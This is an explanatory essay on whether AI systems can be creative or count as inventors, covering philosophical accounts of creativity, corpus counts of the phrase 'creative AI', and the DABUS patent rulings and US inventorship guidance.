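Psychologists often define creativity as originality and effectiveness. The psychologist Mark Runco (2025), in *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, argues that if AI output can meet both requirements, the definition must be too liberal. He adds authenticity, which means honest self-expression, and intentionality, which means making choices mindfully. He thinks AI has no self to express and makes no mindful choices, so its output is "artificial creativity" or perhaps "pseudo-creativity".

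As it stands, this argument assumes its conclusion. Someone who thinks AI is creative could accept the old definition and say that AI meets it. But Runco has an independent reason for looking beyond the product. Psychologists want to explain creativity and help people become more creative. He describes one student who hands in a polished assignment that may have come from a chatbot, and another who hands in a rougher one that she worked out for herself. A teacher who wants students to learn to think should value the rougher one more.

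That is a good reason for teachers and psychologists to study how people produce ideas, but it doesn't follow that everyone should use the word "creativity" the same way. A hospital that needs a new antibiotic, for example, has different interests from a teacher.

The label "pseudo-creativity" also fits poorly. Runco says that earlier psychologists used it for things that look creative but result from other aims, such as becoming famous or shocking people. He adds that pseudo-creative work may be original without being effective, whereas the evolved antenna was effective enough for NASA to launch it. "Artificial creativity" fits better, though it leaves open whether the result is real creativity, as artificial light is real light, or an imitation, like artificial flowers.

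### Creativity as an ability

Peter Langland-Hassan's (2026) account of creativity excludes the spilled paint without requiring intention. If you strum a guitar tuned to a chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise. He thinks training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. A song can come to Young from his subconscious, without his intending it, and still not be a fluke.

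Pearson and colleagues think this is nearly right, but object that a single good result might be a fluke, and that a well-tuned machine might produce the same sort of thing for ever. They define creativity as an ability. Something is creative if it is organised in a way that has already led to at least one new and valuable thing and could lead to others, without depending on pure chance.

We usually can't observe this organisation, so we have to infer it. Pearson and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence, none of which they consider necessary:

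- It succeeds repeatedly.
- Its results are neither random nor rigidly predictable.
- It intended the result, or can explain afterwards how it achieved it.
- Someone designed it to produce new and valuable things.
- It adapts when it meets an obstacle.

Intentions matter on this account because they are good evidence of ability. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but we know she planned *Wuthering Heights* and solved many problems while writing it, so we can be confident she could have written another. We have no such evidence about the person who knocked over the paint.

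The account also explains part of the connection between creativity and praise. Pearson and colleagues suggest that calling something creative expresses approval of how it is organised. We usually express this approval as praise when the thing is a person, but we can approve of how a machine is organised without thinking that it deserves anything.

It is harder to say what has the ability to design antennas. NASA's engineers had to help the program adapt to the new orbit, so the ability could belong to the program alone or to the program and its engineers together. The account doesn't obviously favour either answer. Pearson and colleagues also say that a creative system must work in a "goal-directed" way, but they take this to mean "non-random". That lets them count evolution as creative, though it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

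Other accounts of creativity are more demanding but don't require feelings. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) lists ten requirements, including that a machine identify what is wrong with a situation, observe the effects of its actions, and reconsider the problem. The antenna program would fail several of these.

### Counting "creative AI"

Pearson and colleagues argue that a theory of creativity should broadly fit the way people use the word. They searched Google's collection of books, up to 2022, for the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". "Creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They ran the same search on a 23.5-billion-word collection of online newspapers and magazines and again found a recent rise.

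They admit that this is only suggestive. Some writers who used the phrase may have been denying that creative AI is possible, or describing the debate neutrally, and others may not have thought carefully about the phrase. Both searches covered only English. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

"Creative AI" may often mean AI for creative work, as "creative software" does. Brainard points out that we call a painter's brush a creative tool because it plays a part in creative work, though nobody thinks the brush is creative. The counts could also rise just because people were writing more about AI of every kind.

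A survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which Pearson and colleagues cite, found that people judged artificial agents to be less creative than humans and to have less agency, and that the two judgements tended to go together. This suggests that many people connect creativity with agency, though it can't show whether they think agency is necessary for creativity or only good evidence of it.

Still, the searches are a fair response to Paul and Stokes, who supported the agency condition partly by appealing to what we would say about a sunset. If ordinary speech is evidence about that condition, changes in how people speak can count against it.

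### DABUS

Patent offices faced a version of this dispute when the American inventor Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the inventor of two products. One was a food container with a fractal wall, which repeats a pattern at different scales and provides more surface for heating and cooling. The other was an emergency light that flashes in a pattern Thaler says is hard to ignore.

He calls the system DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. It contains many neural networks, with random noise in and between them. One part produces combinations of ideas and another evaluates them, so it broadly works by variation and selection.

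Weber reports in *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* that Thaler believes DABUS has feelings, dreams and a stream of consciousness, and that it may even be lonely. Thaler briefly considered whether he was projecting himself onto the machine, but dismissed the thought. He told Weber that naming himself as the inventor would have been dishonest, because DABUS had come up with the ideas without being asked to invent anything.

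Thaler also thinks that frustration makes him more creative by disturbing his mind, as noise disturbs DABUS. Petroski, by contrast, thought that inventors learn from frustration what to fix. If Thaler is right, feeling helps people produce new ideas, but a random number generator can serve the same purpose.

In *Can AI invent?*, George and Walsh doubt that DABUS worked alone. Thaler supplied the concepts that it combined, including "container", "surface" and "fractal". A human mentor rewarded promising combinations and cut off others. Someone also had to interpret the output, which began "food drink in fractal bottle increase surface area" for the container. George and Walsh conclude that DABUS was probably a tool, or at a stretch a joint inventor with Thaler.

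Other people have used AI to find inventions and named themselves as the inventors. George and Walsh mention that John Koza and his colleagues received a patent in 2005 for controllers they had discovered with an evolutionary algorithm. The patent lists only the humans as inventors.

### What the courts decided

In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the American appeal court that hears patent cases, ruled against Thaler. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". Because a "person" in law can be a company, the court reasoned that "individual" must be narrower and took it to mean a human being (Foley & Lardner, 2022). Judge Stark said the case might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention, but that "we do not need to ponder these metaphysical matters" (Fed Circuit Blog, 2022).

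The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2023, holding in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Thaler had also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court rejected this, partly because an invention isn't a physical thing that can pass to the owner of the machine that produced it.

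Neither ruling depended on what DABUS had done or felt. In the British case, the patent office could not challenge Thaler's account of the facts, and George and Walsh note that no court had tested his claim that DABUS was the sole inventor. The rulings would apply equally to a machine with rich emotions, and a human who felt nothing could still be an inventor.

The British judges also left open what the law ought to be. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin as saying that the appeal was not about whether advances machines make autonomously should be patentable, or whether the meaning of "inventor" should include machines. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing had said in the Court of Appeal that Parliament would have to amend the Act before machines' inventions could be patented.

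### Conceiving an invention

American law comes closest to the agency condition in its idea of conception. Courts hold that an inventor has conceived an invention once she has "a definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The inventor must know the solution so clearly that someone with ordinary skill could make it without much further research.

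The US Patent and Trademark Office's latest guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), applies this test to everyone, whether or not they used AI. It completely withdrew the February 2024 guidance, which had assessed the human's contribution with a test that courts use for joint inventors. The office now says the joint-inventor test makes no sense for one person working with AI, because an AI system can't be a joint inventor. It says AI systems may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the human who conceived the invention, like laboratory equipment and research databases. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) still treated this as the current position in March 2026.

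But there may be no such human. NASA's engineers had a goal and a research plan, but none of them had the crooked wire in mind until the program produced it. George and Walsh's case is even simpler. They gave a language model part of Thaler's application for the container, followed by the opening words of a description of a second invention. They ran it 25 times and chose the most promising result, a rubber glove with a fractal pattern for grip. They found no American patent application since 1976 with both "glove" and "fractal" in its abstract or claims.

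Perhaps the first person to read about the glove and understand it conceived it, in which case conceiving an invention can mean recognising one. Or perhaps nobody conceived it, and it has no inventor in law. The guidance leaves this open, but it does say that nobody can patent a plant just by noticing that it is unusual and propagating it, because the inventor must also have helped create it. If courts treated AI the same way, NASA's engineers would have a better claim to their antenna than someone who picked the glove from a list would have to the glove, because the engineers wrote the scoring function that led to the antenna.

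Conception doesn't require desire, whether or not creativity does. An engineer who thinks of a complete invention while daydreaming has conceived it, even if they have no wish to see it built.

### Disputes about a word

If people agree on how something came about but still disagree on whether it is creative, their dispute is about the word "creative". This table applies the philosophers' conditions to cases in which the facts are mostly clear.

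| Case | Agency condition | Brainard's curiosity condition | Ability account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knocks paint onto a canvas | Not creative | Not creative | Not creative, because it was a fluke |
| An oyster makes a pearl | Not creative | Not creative | Probably not, because the next pearl will be much the same |
| A carpenter experiments only for money | Creative | Not creative, if curiosity means wanting to know for its own sake | Creative |
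| A program evolves an antenna | Not creative | Not creative | Creative, if the ability belongs to the program |
| A language model finds a counterexample | Depends on whether its goals amount to intentions | Depends on whether it was curious | Creative, if it could do something similar again |

Gaut and Pearson could agree about exactly how the antenna program works and still disagree about whether it was creative. More research on the program wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what "creative" should mean. They might also disagree about whether the language model has intentions, and research could help with that question.

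Whether we call something "creative" can still matter, because we use the word to decide whom to admire. In *Synthetic Disenchantment*, an essay for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Julia Minarik imagines two identical-looking canvases, one by a person and one by an image generator. She values the person's more, because she thinks that calling a work creative appraises the choices that went into it. She allows that AI can sometimes be creative, though less so than people. She also allows that a medical breakthrough by a machine is still valuable as a medical breakthrough, so someone who cares only about the result has no reason to disagree with her.

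Patents raise the different question of whom the law should reward. One purpose of a patent is to encourage people to invent things and publish them. DABUS may need no encouragement, but the prospect of a patent might encourage someone to build and run such a machine. Parliament could protect the machine's inventions for that reason without deciding that the machine was creative.

Thaler's claim that DABUS invented the container by itself is at least partly testable. Someone could run the system again with concepts that Thaler hadn't chosen and without a mentor to reward it, then ask engineers who had never worked with it whether they could find an invention in the output.
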